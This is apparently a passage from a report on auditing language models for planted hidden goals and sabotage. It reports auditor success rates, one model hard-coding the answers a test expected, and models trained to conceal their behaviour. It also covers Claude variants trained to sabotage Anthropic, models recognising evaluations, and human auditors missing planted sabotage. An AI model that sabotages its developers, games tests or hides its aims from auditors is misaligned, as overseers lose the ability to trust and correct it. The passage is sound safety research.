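| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
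|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Best behavioural tool, which continues many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five tools that used internal states raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training in concealment. On models with stronger concealment training, success fell by nearly four percentage points. Steering towards honesty did harm partly because the steered models produced confessions to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then pursued.

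The auditor often had the evidence but failed to interpret it. For example, one model hard-coded the answers a test expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. The low scores therefore reflect the auditor as well as the tools, and a more capable auditor might do better with the same features. The auditor also had no list of rival hypotheses to test, so it had to think of the right one itself.

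The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily auditors find it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually readable traces, which would make these audits too easy. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that some models with planted behaviours had lost general abilities during fine-tuning. Across 19 models, a tool that translates intermediate activations into words revealed the planted behaviour more often in those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76), so a tool that fails on a damaged model might work on a healthy one. Success rates on planted goals therefore don't directly indicate how often auditors would find a goal that arose by itself.

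Human auditors also miss a great deal. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports 104 audits of AI safety research projects, some of which contained planted sabotage. Auditors had 155 opportunities to identify a sabotage mechanism. They fully identified 27, partly identified 14 and missed 114. Finding one serious flaw in a project didn't ensure that they found the others. The auditors read records of the research and did not examine a network's internals, so the result concerns how well people recognise sabotage when the evidence is in the records they read.

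### What developers claim from their audits

Developers may use audits in a *safety case*, a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Anthropic, for example, has cited its pre-deployment audits as evidence that its Claude models are unlikely to sabotage the company's work.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested such an audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic and used two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a human researcher then had two hours to classify the five models. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

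The automated auditor clearly identified only one saboteur in its overall reports and scores. Its summaries of individual transcripts usually described the sabotage correctly, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the comparison harder than it would be in practice.

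Treutlein and colleagues claim that the audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. They do not claim this for models that hide their aims, sabotage subtly or recognise evaluations, all of which they list as future work. The evidence was behavioural, drawn from what the models did and wrote, including their written reasoning. It supports a claim about visible sabotage but does not show which goal, if any, a well-behaved model is pursuing.

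*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that this is a general problem, because laws assume outside verifiers can establish more than their access allows. It proposes adding mechanistic evidence to behavioural tests, starting with a pilot, but accepts that the pilot could establish only a limited amount about models of the current size. When the intended algorithm is a goal, a useful pilot would start with one named rival goal, such as pleasing raters. Investigators would record in advance how changing the suspected internal variable should alter the model's answers, then test that prediction in situations where the user and the rater want different things.
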